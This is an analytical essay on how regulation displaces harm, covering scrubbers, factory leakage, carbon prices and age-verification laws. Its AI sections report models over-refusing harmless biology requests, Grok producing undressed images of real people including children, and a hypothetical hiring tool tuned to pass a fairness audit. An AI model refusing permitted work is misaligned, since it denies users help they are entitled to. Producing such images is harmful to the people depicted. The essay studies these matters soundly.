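Only the IMO could regulate discharges across the whole ocean. It has been working on the issue since 2019 and had planned to finish by 2026. In February 2026 one of its sub-committees considered limits on scrubber discharges in Particularly Sensitive Sea Areas, which the IMO designates for special protection. According to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR 13)* (2026), the sub-committee concluded that a government proposing a new area should first assess the risk by an agreed method and then decide whether a limit is reasonable.

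The main committee accepted this in the spring and asked for proposals on wider controls in 2027. In *IMO MEPC 84*, a summary for a supplier of ships' monitoring equipment, Lovering writes that the committee wanted more scientific assessment first and moved the target date for the work to 2027. It met again at the start of December. *Klimablockade auf See*, by the marine conservation group OceanCare, highlights results on climate rules, underwater noise and a proposed protected area off Oman, but none on scrubbers.

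The demand for a risk assessment puts the burden of proof on governments that want to stop scrubbers discharging into the water. The Clean Shipping Alliance, a group of companies that use scrubbers, relies on it to oppose a ban that Greenland plans for 2027. Ship & Bunker's *Clean Shipping Alliance Questions Basis for Greenland Scrubber Discharge Ban* (2026) reports that the alliance asked which specific risks Greenland had identified and how. The alliance also argued that regulators should compare "complete fuel pathways", because making marine gas oil also harms the environment and scrubbers remove particles and metals from the air as well as sulphur.

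The alliance is right that a fair comparison has to include every outlet, but it applies that standard only to the ban. When the IMO accepted scrubbers as equivalent to clean fuel, it required equivalence only for sulphur in the air. A full comparison would also have included the sea.

### Scrubbers on land

Power stations also use scrubbers. Gibson cites a 2009 report by the journalist Charles Duhigg about a US power plant that fitted them in response to lawsuits over air quality and then emptied the liquid waste into a river.

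Most equipment for catching particulates (fine dust and soot) leaves waste. According to Gibson, fabric filters leave solid waste, wet scrubbers leave liquid or solid waste, and incineration turns some pollutants into carbon dioxide. A plant that switches to washed coal has less to catch, but the washing leaves slurry at another site. Gibson also quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, as calling such side effects "normal" and saying that in most cases they should not prevent the use of the equipment.

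In 2015 the EPA issued a rule on water discharges from power stations that targeted the waste streams from air pollution equipment. That year it also set technical requirements for the landfills and ponds that hold coal ash, which had been exempt from much of federal waste law. Gibson expected both rules to constrain companies. They came six years after Duhigg's report and long after the first scrubbers.

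Duhigg's example is a single plant, and Gibson calls it anecdotal. Finding out whether air rules regularly shift pollution from air to water requires data on many plants, including unregulated ones.

### Factories next to a failing monitor

The EPA sets limits for six common air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. If a single monitor in a county records too much of one of them, the agency can declare the whole county in violation. The state then writes a plan to bring the county back within the limit. The plan usually includes permits that limit emissions from individual plants. Gibson studied violations of the particulate limit.

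The data come from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which large plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land each year. The register began in 1987, but Gibson drops the years before 1992 because a change in reporting requirements made recorded pollution jump sixfold between 1990 and 1991.

Formally, every plant in a violating county is subject to the state's plan. Gibson plotted each plant's air emissions against its distance from the failing monitor to see which plants the states actually targeted. Emissions were far below the plant's usual level right beside the monitor, but the difference shrank with distance and disappeared at about one kilometre. The monitor's reading decides whether the county passes, and states seem to have concentrated on the few plants near it and left the others largely alone, perhaps because that was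 the cheapest way to enforce the law.

Gibson therefore counts a plant as regulated if it was within 1.07 kilometres of a failing monitor in the previous year. The study compares each plant's emissions with its own emissions before regulation, allowing for changes that affected all plants in a given year. Regulated plants' emissions into air fell by 38% and their emissions into water rose by 105%, with no clear change in what they sent to landfill or recycling.

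There are good reasons to think that regulation caused these changes. Industry produces only about a quarter of the particulates in an average county, so a single plant rarely determines whether a monitor fails. Air emissions were roughly flat in the years before regulation. States must place monitors mainly according to where people live, and can rarely move them. As a check, Gibson looked at plants that were near failing monitors but released nothing into the air. These plants had no reason to respond to the rules, and their water emissions barely changed.

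The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 6% to about 300%, so "doubled" is only a central estimate.

The doubling in water emissions is also less severe than it sounds, because plants release about six times as much into the air as into water, according to Gibson. A typical plant might therefore start with 600 pounds going into the air and 100 into the water, and end with 372 and 205. Water emissions rise by 105 pounds while air emissions fall by 228, so a little under half of the air reduction has moved to water. By the condition for net harm, the rule still helps unless a pound does more than about 2.2 times as much damage in the water as in the air. This is only an illustration, because it combines averages from different groups of plants and Gibson does not estimate the damage.

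The response also seems to differ between industries, though Gibson warns that the samples are small and the differences only suggestive. Metal producers hardly reduced air emissions but increased water emissions by 219%. Makers of wood products cut air emissions by 65% and roughly tripled their on-site land emissions. Power companies and other utilities cut air emissions by 58% and raised land emissions almost sixfold. Where a plant sent its pollution may have depended on which equipment suited its waste.

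### The same company's other plants

A company with several plants can also run the unregulated ones harder. Gibson looked at plants in counties that met the air standards. In the 2016 draft, their air emissions rose by 13% for each plant the state regulated that belonged to the same company in the same broad industry.

Sister plants are usually smaller polluters, but there are many of them. The average company that had a regulated plant had 1.4 of them, each of which had released 8,970 pounds of particulates a year into the air. It also had 21 sister plants that released 717 pounds each. The draft multiplies these out:

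reduction at regulated plants = 1.4 × 0.38 × 8,970 ≈ 4,772 pounds

increase at sister plants = 21 × 0.13 × 1.4 × 717 ≈ 2,740 pounds

The leakage rate is 2,740 ÷ 4,772, or 57%. Companies that appeared to cut their emissions by 4,772 pounds really cut them by about 2,032.

Gibson's paper came out in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2019 with some changes. Its abstract gives the same figure for water and a lower one for sister plants.

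| Effect of regulation | 2016 draft | Published abstract, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Air emissions at regulated plants | −38% | not given |
| Water emissions at regulated plants | +105% | +105% |
| Ratio of water to air emissions | +177% | +177% |
| Air emissions at sister plants | +13% | +11% |
| Share of the reduction offset by sister plants | 57% | not given |

The 38% and the 57% are therefore best treated as draft figures. If the published 11% replaces the 13% in the calculation and nothing else changes, the leakage rate falls to about 49%. The margin of error matters more than this revision, because the draft's 95% range for sister plants (about 3% to 23%) is by itself consistent with leakage of anywhere from an eighth to all of the reduction.

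Other evidence supports the finding that emissions moved within companies. In *Intrafirm Leakage*, Soliman studied US rules on ozone, another of the six pollutants. Companies increased emissions at their unregulated plants and moved plants out of regulated areas, which together offset the entire reduction at regulated plants. The effect was strongest in highly productive companies and in industries whose goods are easy to transport. Gibson also checked plants whose sister plants were in a violating county but more than eight kilometres from the failing monitor, too far away for the state to have pressed them to cut emissions. Emissions at the plants Gibson checked did not rise.

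A leakage rate of 57% does not necessarily cancel more than half of the benefit. The sister plants are in places with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people nearby, so fewer people breathe each pound of dust. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it, and Gibson concludes that a rule of this kind for carbon would be largely ineffective.

### Why earlier studies found nothing

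Gibson describes three earlier studies that looked for a shift in pollution from air to other media and found none that the air rules had caused. Sigman (1996) studied chlorinated solvents from metal and manufacturing plants, Greenstone (2003) studied the iron and steel industry, and Gamper-Rabindran (2009) studied chemical makers' emissions of volatile organic compounds, vapours that help to form smog. Sigman did find that plants moved solvents between outlets in response to the price of hazardous waste disposal, so those plants were able to shift their pollution.

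Gibson gives two reasons for the different results. One is that Greenstone and Gamper-Rabindran treated every plant in a violating county as regulated. Three quarters of the plants in the violating counties Gibson studied were more than 3.8 kilometres from a failing monitor, where the rules had no visible effect. If one plant in twenty doubles its water emissions and the other nineteen keep theirs the same, the average rises by only 5%, which is easy to miss.

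The other reason is that both studies measured changes from one year to the next. A plant typically makes one large cut in emissions a year or two after regulation begins, then stays at the new level. If that cut is 38%, the average change over ten years is only about 5% a year.

When Gibson applied these designs to the newer data, even the fall in air emissions shrank from 38% to between 1% and 8%. This is the strongest argument for Gibson's side, because a method that can hardly detect the reduction the rule was meant to produce is unlikely to detect a side effect. Anyone who evaluates an AI law could make the same mistake. If a regulator pressures three of the fifty companies the law covers, an average over all fifty will show little change in the targeted harm or in any other.

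Gibson's design also has weaknesses. It leaves few regulated plants, and the increase in water emissions is no longer statistically significant at some other distances. But Gibson chose the 1.07-kilometre distance using the data on air emissions, which limits the scope for picking one that happened to produce a large effect on water.

The earlier results may also be partly right, because Gibson studied particulates, and equipment that controls solvent vapours may not produce dirty water in the same way. This explanation fits iron and steel less well, since metal producers had the largest increase in water emissions in Gibson's study.

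### What the register leaves out

Plants report their own figures to the Toxic Release Inventory, usually estimated with engineering models instead of measured. The EPA can fine a company for false reports but not for high emissions, which should reduce the temptation to understate them. Honest estimates can still be wrong, though. A plant that installs a wet scrubber has to recalculate where its waste goes, and some of the rise in reported water pollution could come from the new calculation. Small plants don't have to report at all.

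The register also measures releases in pounds, though a pound of one chemical can be far more toxic than a pound of another. When Gibson weighted the releases by toxicity, the estimated increase in on-site water emissions was larger but much less precise, and there were signs that plants were moving some of their most toxic releases into waste piles and into water they sent elsewhere for treatment. The main results do not use these toxicity weights, partly because the weight for a single chemical can vary a thousandfold depending on how it is calculated.

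## From one kind of AI harm to another

A ship's scrubber takes sulphur out of the exhaust and puts it in the sea. An AI developer may do something similar if it reduces a measured harm, such as abusive answers from a chatbot, in a way that increases an unmeasured one. This could happen when developers pay people to read disturbing material so that users never see it, or when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones. A system could also pass a fairness test for every group tested while treating other groups worse.

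A critic could object that every safeguard has side effects and that no rule caused these. The counterfactual test can show whether a rule caused a harm, but it also matters who set the rule. Developers often set their own standards, under public pressure or to sell a product, before any law requires them to. A side effect of a company's own standard does not show that AI laws displace harm, but it can show what to expect if a law required the same thing.

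### The people who read the worst material

A language model learns from text on the internet and can reproduce the abuse in it. To prevent this, developers pay people to read samples and label them as hateful, violent or sexual. The developers use the labels to train a filter that stops similar text before it reaches users. This reduces abusive output, but the labellers have to read abusive text.

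OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT. The labellers were outsourced workers in Kenya, as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). They labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for a contractor called Sama, according to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Most research on the health effects covers content moderators, who decide which posts a social media platform should remove. Their work is similar to that of the ChatGPT labellers, but moderators often watch videos, whereas the labellers read text, so the figures may not apply exactly.

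*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group, which most such studies lack. Trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators in the United States and 26 other technology workers, who labelled data or did customer support and did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. The moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, a ratio consistent with six of the 19 moderators and one of the 26 other workers. Interviewers also rated the moderators' symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as more severe, though the average was still low and only one moderator met the criteria for diagnosis. The sample is tiny, and people who take moderation jobs may differ from those who don't. Still, some of the comparison workers also labelled data, so the difference points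 to the material rather than to labelling itself.

Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who worked for international contractors. Nearly half scored above the usual cut-off for depression, and about a quarter scored above the usual cut-off for PTSD. Daily hours spent on distressing content did not clearly predict symptoms, but a poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression.

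Working conditions may also explain why moderators in Africa seem to be worse off than others. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 of them and found moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress in 55%. Their average score on a standard questionnaire was 21.9, compared with 10.7 in an earlier survey of moderators on other continents and 9.9 in the general population. In interviews, moderators described job advertisements that mentioned only customer service or translation, work permits that expired while they waited for longer ones, and confidentiality agreements that stopped them from talking about the job. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted the most distressed moderators.

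Investigations by campaigners and journalists have found similar problems among people who label data for AI, though these investigations can't show how common the problems are. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines and describes PTSD and substance dependence. Testers who try to provoke a model into harmful answers have a further problem, because they role-play with the model and so help to create the material that distresses them (*When Testing AI Tests Us*, 2025).

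Pay for data work is often low, even in rich countries. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that labellers in Kenya were still underpaid and had begun to organise.

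Companies dispute parts of this account. Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and pays at least the local minimum wage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models states that the company still uses crowd workers for safety evaluation and writes wellness standards into its contracts with the platforms that supply the workers.

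The counterfactual test separates two harms that these accounts treat as one. Without a standard against abusive output, nobody would need to label abuse in order to filter it, so the distress from that work is displaced harm. The low pay is mostly residual, because people who label harmless data for AI companies are badly paid too. Some of the distressing work is also unrelated to safety. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes workers who sort and annotate material so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. This makes the product more capable, so a company would want it with or without safety rules.

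OpenAI hired the Kenyan labellers to meet a standard it had set itself. Perrigo's article appeared in January 2023, more than a year and a half before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Public pressure probably played a part, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of company policy.

Net harm may well still have fallen. One person's labels can help train a filter that protects millions of users, so the share of the harm that moves to labellers is likely to be small. But each passage does more damage to a labeller than to a user, because a user might see one vile passage a month while a labeller may read them for hours every day. The harm also moves to people with less money and less access to treatment. Automation could make this worse for the remaining labellers. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as machines take over routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex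 and disturbing cases.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers usually train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model may learn to react to alarming words instead of dangerous intentions, and then refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon because the question resembles one about blowing up a house. Researchers call this over-refusal.

The simplest way to measure over-refusal is to write harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many the model refuses. XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, has 250 of them. A model that answers everything would score perfectly on these, so a good test also needs requests that the model should refuse.

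*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology requests. The requests in a set describe the same task and differ only in the target protein. The harmless request concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline one a protein from a dangerous germ, and the "dual-use" one a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In May 2026, the researchers put each request to 19 models five times and had three other AI models judge whether the responses were refusals. A model's score is its refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every dual-use request and no harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0.

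| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.01 |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of the harmless requests, but several also answered nearly everything else. Mistral Large 3 refused only one of 75 attempts at a separate set of plainly harmful requests.

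Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests rose by 43 percentage points. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening brought no gain in detecting harmful requests, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement. Opus 4.7 may be better at catching people who disguise what they want, which these requests don't test. Refusing every dual-use request may not be ideal either, since some ask for a protein that binds to a toxin, which is how a treatment might work.

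The same tension appears in more recent models, where the average doesn't show which users are most affected. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Such questions may make up most of what a biologist asks, though most users never ask them.

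Anthropic knowingly accepted this drawback. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 without its safeguards is as good at hacking as Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they can hinder legitimate users, who may retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

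Refusal rates also count every refusal equally. A student might lose a minute rephrasing a question, but a refusal could do far more harm to a parent asking what to do about a child who has swallowed pills. Weidener and colleagues describe automated research workflows that stop entirely if the model refuses one step.

Some over-refusal is avoidable. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that the stock apology at the start of most training refusals teaches models to react to surface features. They trained copies of four small models on the same 256 dangerous requests and varied only the responses, giving some copies an apology followed by an explanation of the danger and others the explanation alone. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless requests when trained with the apology, 71% when trained on the explanation alone, and 80% when that explanation also named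 the specific dangerous act.

Safety slipped a little when Kim and Kim dropped the apology. Llama's rate of answering harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Mistral-7B improved from 49% to 75% on harmless requests, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 4% on the first test and from 0% to 6% on the second. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous requests are and how much damage an answer does. It probably is for abusive jokes and probably isn't for bioweapons. The models are far smaller than commercial ones.

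With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to judge whether an answer is safe instead of whether the user means harm, so a model can explain a risky subject in general terms and leave out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote its definition of forbidden content with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained its filter, which now blocks many fewer benign requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported in September that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The filters on top of the model still block some legitimate work.

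Over-refusal passes the counterfactual test, because a model with no refusal training or filters would have little reason to refuse a question about balloons. The rule behind it is again company policy. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all work under the same American laws, yet in RefusalBench their leading models refused between 3% and 77% of the harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a developer's home region predicted its refusal rate, but they tested only one European model and six Asian ones, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

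### Groups that the test leaves out

A fairness test usually compares how often a system gives different groups a good result. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, and the tool passes 55% of men and 45% of women. The company adjusts the tool until men and women pass at the same rate, and checks that white and Black applicants also pass at equal rates.

| Group | Applicants | Passed before | Passed after |
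|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 500 | 275 (55%) | 250 (50%) |
| All women | 500 | 225 (45%) | 250 (50%) |
| All white applicants | 800 | 400 (50%) | 400 (50%) |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| White men | 400 | 220 (55%) | 180 (45%) |
| White women | 400 | 180 (45%) | 220 (55%) |
| Black men | 100 | 55 (55%) | 70 (70%) |
| Black women | 100 | 45 (45%) | 30 (30%) |

After the change, the tool gets a perfect result on sex and on race, but the pass rate for Black women has fallen from 45% to 30%, less than half the rate for Black men. Gains for white women and Black men offset this loss in the totals. The company could also have reached a perfect result by passing half of every group, and a test of only the top four rows would score both outcomes the same.

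In this example, 15 Black women lose an interview because of how the company responded to the test, so the harm is displaced. If the original tool had already passed only 30 Black women, the harm would be residual, even with the same final figures. An auditor cannot tell displaced harm from residual harm by looking at the finished tool alone, and needs the pass rates from before the adjustment.

Testing every combination only partly solves the problem, because the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, seven racial categories, five age bands and a yes or no for disability make 140 combinations. With 1,000 applicants, each group averages about seven people. If each person in a group of seven has an even chance of passing, luck alone typically moves the group's pass rate by 19 percentage points. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools stops at combinations of sex and race.

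A group that appears in no category has even less protection. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes workshops in which queer participants examined AI systems for harm to their communities. Four of them looked at how content is labelled as harmful or not, and described labellers unfamiliar with queer culture who marked drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful but passed equivalent heterosexual material. A filter trained on those labels would remove the queer material too. Participants also pointed out that queer labellers read a lot of hatred directed at people like themselves, and that in hostile countries they cannot safely explain why it distresses them.

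These examples come from a few participants, so they show a plausible route but not the size of the harm. The filter does pass the counterfactual test, since without it nobody's drag performance would be taken down. The hiring example remains a prediction until someone shows that a company satisfied a fairness test by making a combined or unlisted group worse off than before.

### If a law asked for the same thing

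The critic is right about laws so far, because the harm to labellers and the over-refusal resulted from companies' own standards. But that is no reason to expect laws to do better. A law that measured what the companies measure would give them the same reasons to move harm, and would be harder to change when side effects appeared.

If a law set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and counted nothing else, Kimi K2.6 would do better than Grok 4.20 on the dual-use requests in RefusalBench. Kimi refused 95.3% of them and Grok refused 81.7%, but Kimi also refused nine in ten harmless requests. A developer whose model fell short could comply by making it refuse more requests of every kind, which is easier than teaching it to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Current laws mostly don't create this incentive. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish and report but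 doesn't require their models to refuse anything.

Some side effects would also be more likely to last than others. Over-refusal annoys paying customers, who complain and can leave, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter within months of launching Fable 5. Labellers are not customers, and many have signed agreements not to talk about their work. A rejected job applicant doesn't normally learn the pass rate for people of the same sex and race. Market pressure will do little for either group, so if a rule on AI outputs makes their situation worse, the harm is likely to last until somebody measures it.

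## To another place, product or provider

Leakage moves harm without changing its kind, unlike a cross-media shift. It happens in three ways. A company can move the activity, as when a steelmaker closes a furnace in a country that charges for carbon dioxide and builds one in a country that doesn't. Customers can switch suppliers, for example if builders start buying foreign steel because it has become cheaper. A company can also shift activity to a plant or product it already has that the rule doesn't cover, as US manufacturers did when they increased output at their unregulated plants.

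These routes take very different amounts of time. Building a new furnace takes years and a great deal of money, while an existing plant can increase output just by adding shifts. Switching to another website takes a few seconds.

### Carbon prices and the factories that stayed

Economists have studied leakage most closely for carbon dioxide, where a rule achieves nothing if every tonne saved at home reappears abroad.

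Many forecasts of carbon leakage come from simulations. Schlott, Hofmann and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of inhomogeneous carbon prices on the cost-optimal design*, modelled a simplified European power system in which the carbon price varied with each country's income per person. They found significant leakage, because coal remained a major source of power in eastern Europe. Such a model computes the cheapest system that meets demand, so it uses every price difference that the power lines allow. Real power companies respond more slowly because they have existing plants and long contracts, and because governments object when power stations close.

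Measurements have mostly found less leakage. The main test is the EU's emissions trading system, which since 2005 has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry and made companies hold an allowance for each tonne. According to *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021), Naegele and Zaklan looked at trade in manufactured goods, including the carbon that went into making them, and found no evidence that the system had caused leakage. An earlier study also found no significant leakage, but it did not explore whether companies were gradually investing elsewhere. This is a serious gap because if a steelmaker kept its old furnace running and built the next one abroad, the leakage would not show up for years.

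The simulation and the measurements are compatible. Schlott and colleagues simulated different carbon prices in different European countries, whereas the EU trading system has a single price, so a power company cannot avoid it by moving emissions from Germany to Poland. Electricity also crosses borders more easily than cement.

A factory might stay in Europe if the carbon price adds less to the cost of its goods than shipping adds to the cost of imports. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and shipping a tonne of steel from abroad costs 60 euros. At a carbon price of 20 euros, European steel costs 40 euros more to make, so builders keep buying it. At 80 euros, it costs 160 euros more, and they switch to imports.

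The EU also gave many free allowances to industries that might move. If the steelmaker receives 1.8 free allowances for each tonne of steel, it pays for only 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That comes to 16 euros even at the higher price of 80 euros a tonne, so the builders stay with it. The steelmaker still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell each unused allowance for 80 euros.

Allowances were also cheap for much of the 2010s, often less than 10 euros. The European evidence therefore shows that leakage does not always defeat a rule, since leakage happens only if complying costs more than moving. It does not show that a high carbon price would avoid leakage without free allowances or some other protection, such as a charge on imports.

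### One hundred hours of browsing

The closest measured case online concerns pornography. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornographic websites to check that their users are adults, usually with an identity document or credit card details. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether a US state could sue it.

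*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 550,000 people who had agreed to install tracking software on their computers or phones. It compares states where Pornhub had closed with states where it had not yet closed or never did, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after it. The comparison is reasonable because time spent on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups before the closures.

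Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 biggest adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied, and these continued. Another 30 continued on sites that had restricted access, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN routes a connection through a computer elsewhere, so a Texan can appear to be in New York. About 10 hours moved from complying sites to non-complying ones, and people stopped spending the other 10.

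Only the 10 hours that moved are displacement. The 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the law, so they reflect a failure of enforcement. The 30 hours mostly come from the same people watching the same sites with a disguised location. The leakage rate is calculated from the underlying figures, in minutes per device per week, which look small because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

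| | Before the block | Change | With the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that restricted access | 2.39 | −0.98 | 1.41 |
| Sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | +0.49 | 2.78 |
| All 25 sites | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

The leakage rate is 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5, so half of the reduction on complying sites reappeared on the others. Total viewing fell by only about 10%, mostly because half of it was on sites that ignored the laws and because people got around the blocks on the rest. Leakage mattered less, since total viewing would have fallen by only about 21% even if nobody had switched sites.

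Users adjusted much faster than factories do. Time spent on Pornhub dropped and levelled off within about a week, and almost all of the viewing that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues also tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift towards them, so the evidence does not support the fear that blocking a big site drives its users to fringe sites.

The 30-hour figure may be too high. The tracking software did not record VPN use, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained on restricted sites as circumvention. On Pornhub, 46% of the time remained, and on the other restricted sites more than three-quarters did. Some of those other sites let people in after an age check, so part of the viewing there could have been by adults who proved their age, as the laws intended. Brown and colleagues expect that such cases made little difference.

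The records also miss private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones. Brown and colleagues did find both VPN use and switching in every group they examined.

A bigger problem is that the laws are meant to protect children, but the panel contains only adults. The study observed users moving, but it did not measure the harm that lawmakers had in mind. Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence about children. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would also get around the laws. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which suggests that some children stopped watching.

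Sites that ignored the laws now face growing pressure. Florida has sued XVideos and XNXX. The European Commission has issued preliminary findings against both sites, along with Pornhub and Stripchat, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission criticised their risk assessments and their reliance on users to state their own age. If these cases force the sites to check ages, people who leave Pornhub will have fewer popular alternatives.

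### Why searches give a different picture

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. They compared each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such a law, to estimate what searches would have been had the state not passed one. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main non-complying site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%.

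The fall and the rise in searches are similar in size, but this doesn't show that nearly everyone switched, because they are percentages of different totals and Google Trends reports relative popularity, not the number of searches. In the browsing data, the non-complying sites gained only half the traffic that the complying sites lost. Their traffic rose by 21%, far less than the 48% rise in searches might suggest.

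The two methods also treat VPN users differently. Google works out where a person is from their internet address, so a Texan who searches for Pornhub through a server in New York is counted in New York, and the Texas figure falls even though the person is still watching. Brown and colleagues knew each device's home location from the owner's registration, so the same person remained in the Texas figures. The rise in searches for VPN services shows that more people were interested in them, but not how many installed one or what they did with it.

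The studies agree on the direction of each change, and Lang and colleagues think total viewing probably fell. Search data are free and quick to analyse, so they can give a regulator an early sign that users are moving. But calculating a leakage rate requires a measure of use that follows people to the other site.

### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

The clearest example involving AI began on the social network X, where Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account that replies to people's posts. In late 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied a sample based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women. Some of the victims were children, and Vergnolle (2026),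 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

In January 2026, after a public outcry, X restricted the Grok account that replied to posts, but the Grok app and website kept producing undressed images of people. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that X's measures also did not apply to people who used the Grok assistant built into X.

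X then said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This block depends on where the user is, but the person in the photograph may be somewhere else. Someone in a country without such a law could still use Grok to undress a woman in a photograph who lives in Britain, and people in Britain could see the result. A user in Britain might also get round the block with a VPN, as many Pornhub users did.

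This is the third route, in which a company restricts one product while another of its products still does the same thing. The evidence counts as observed conduct because nobody outside the company has published a count of the images that the app and website made before and after X restricted the account. Only the extra images made by people who switched from the account to the app or website would be displaced harm.

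AI Forensics could study the replies on X because they were public, but images made in an app would be hard to count because users receive them privately. Moving users from the reply account to the app probably does some good, since fewer strangers see each image. But because researchers can't see the images made in the app, a fall in the number on X could mean either that people had stopped making them or that they were making them elsewhere.

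International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

### Laws that stop at the platform

British law treated Grok's products differently. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. An image that Grok posts on X is covered because other users can see it. An image that the separate Grok app makes for one person is generally not covered unless it is pornographic, and then the Act only requires the app to check that the user is an adult. Ofcom therefore could not investigate illegal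 images that the separate app created.

Other British laws do not have the same gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one, whichever product a person uses. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is investigating X and xAI over how Grok uses people's personal data.

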